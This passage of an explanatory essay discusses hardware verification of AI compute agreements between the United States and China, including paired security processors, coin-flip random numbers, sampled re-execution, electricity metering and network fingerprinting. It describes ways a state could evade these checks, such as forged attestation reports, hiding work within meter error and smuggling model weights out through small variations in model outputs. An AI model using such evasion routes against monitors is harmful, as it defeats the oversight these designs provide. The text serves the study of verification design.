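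A dishonest American processor could then no longer approve a false report by itself. Both sides would still have to trust whatever compares the two outputs. The proposal is to put that component inside nested enclosures, with each bloc building one of them. The security hardware's cost might rise from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

How much a second root of trust helps depends on how likely the two are to fail together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If they are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If whatever corrupts one always corrupts the other, the chance stays at 10% and the second adds nothing. If a shared cause has a 9% chance of corrupting both, and separate causes account for the remaining percentage point of each, the chance that both are corrupt is just over 9%.

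Two American vendors would be a poor pair because both could receive the same secret order. An American and a Chinese vendor are unlikely to help the same government, but their processors could still come from the same factory or use the same weak signature algorithm. A weak algorithm can affect many products at once, as the December 2026 disclosure showed.

Doubling the processors also makes a shutdown easier. Forging a report requires both processors to be corrupt, but one corrupt processor can cause a shutdown by disagreeing with the other. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 19%. China might therefore be better protected against false reports from Virginia but more exposed to a shutdown in Shanghai.

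Harack and colleagues propose a different kind of pair, in which one system would use enclaves and the other would use network equipment to record a fingerprint of all the data passing through it. The two systems have less in common than two security processors do, and a backdoor in the AI chip would not automatically corrupt the network record. But both systems would still depend on cryptography.

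### Random numbers from both sides

If one side supplies the random numbers for a verification system, it can choose ones that suit it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* avoids this with a coin-flip protocol, in which each side uses its own device.

1. The American device picks a number, say 1011, and the Chinese device picks another, say 0110. Each sends the other only a hash of its number.
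2. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They add the numbers bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and get 1101.

Numbers used in practice would be much longer, because anyone can calculate the hashes of all 16 four-bit numbers and see which one matches. Neither side can predict or steer the result if the other picked its number at random. A malicious device also can't carry out Bernstein's attack on mixed random numbers, because it has to pick its number before it sees the other one. The side that reveals last could still refuse to continue if it disliked the result, but the other side would notice.

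In the paper's design, these numbers replace arbitrary values in network traffic, such as connection identifiers, which a cheat could otherwise use to send hidden messages. States could also use them to choose which pieces of work to check. They would be less useful as secret keys, because both devices hold a copy. If China wanted to protect a model from the United States, it would have to make the key with a generator it trusted and keep the American device out of the process. Even then, it would hand the key to an American chip whenever the model ran on one.

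### Repeating a sample of the work

A forged report describes work that the chips did not do. One way to catch it is to repeat some of the declared work on other machines and compare the results. Harack and colleagues suggest doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together.

1. As the American data centre works, it sends China short fingerprints of its data, code and results. These reveal nothing useful, but they prevent the operator from changing the records later.
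2. China picks some of the fingerprints at random.
3. The operator sends the matching records to the neutral data centre, which checks them against the fingerprints and repeats the calculation.
4. China learns whether the work passed but never sees the records.

The number of checks can be fairly small. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. But if only one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The method is therefore suited to detecting violations that require a lot of computing.

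Reproducing the result shows the records are consistent, but a cheat could try to invent consistent records for a training run that never happened. Baker and colleagues list further tests to rule this out, though they say it is unclear which would be enough.

Choosing hardware for the neutral data centre is also difficult. If it used the same American chips, a backdoor in them could allow the false result to pass a second time. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the program to run on chips that the checking state trusts. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the checkers would have to accept small discrepancies, in which a cheat might hide something. Simulating the original chip exactly would avoid both problems, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this could take around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

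### Measurements outside the chip

A cheating state could do all the declared work honestly and also run a forbidden project. Repeating the declared work would not expose that project, so Baker and colleagues also want to measure how much work the chips do in total, for example with electricity meters.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. If the declared work explains only 600,000 of them and the meters show that the chips were busy the whole time, the operator has to account for the other 300,000, even if it can forge a signature. But if the measurements could be wrong by 5%, the operator could hide 45,000 chip-days, enough to run 500 chips on something else for the whole period.

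The fingerprinting design monitors the data centre's cables instead. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor, because each would own part of the equipment and get a copy of what the other's part sends. Optical splitters, simple parts that divide a beam of light, would provide the copies. China's device could record a fingerprint of all the traffic in and out of the Virginia data centre, and the American operator could check that the device was sending only fingerprints to China.

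This is still a design on paper, and the full device needs testing. It also works only if data can't leave the building any other way, so somebody would have to look for hidden radios and cables. Even the monitored traffic could carry secrets, because an AI model's answers can vary slightly without being provably wrong. In the paper's worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could secretly send out about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Stricter control over how the chips calculate could prevent much of this leakage.

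External devices could contain backdoors too, but they can be simpler than an AI processor and use older chip technology, which both sides are better able to inspect. States could also add some of them to existing data centres, whereas Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools of this kind could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to give up their secrets. That seems plausible for large training runs, provided the states first build and attack the equipment themselves.

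With these measures in place, a stolen signing key would no longer be enough to deceive China about the Virginia data centre. The United States would also have to explain the electricity use, keep the network record consistent and supply work that produced the same results when someone reran it. Attestation would still be useful as one source of evidence among several, because it can show exactly which code ran and an electricity meter can't.

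The measures would do less for China in Shanghai. Its control of the cables could limit leakage, but no outside measurement can prevent a chip from shutting down. Baker and colleagues suggest that if an agreement required licences to operate the chips, a small set of the operator's own chips could issue them while the other side watches. The United States would then see every licence but could not withhold one. This would remove a declared kill switch but not a hidden one. China's only real protection against a hidden switch would be enough chips from other vendors to manage without the American ones.
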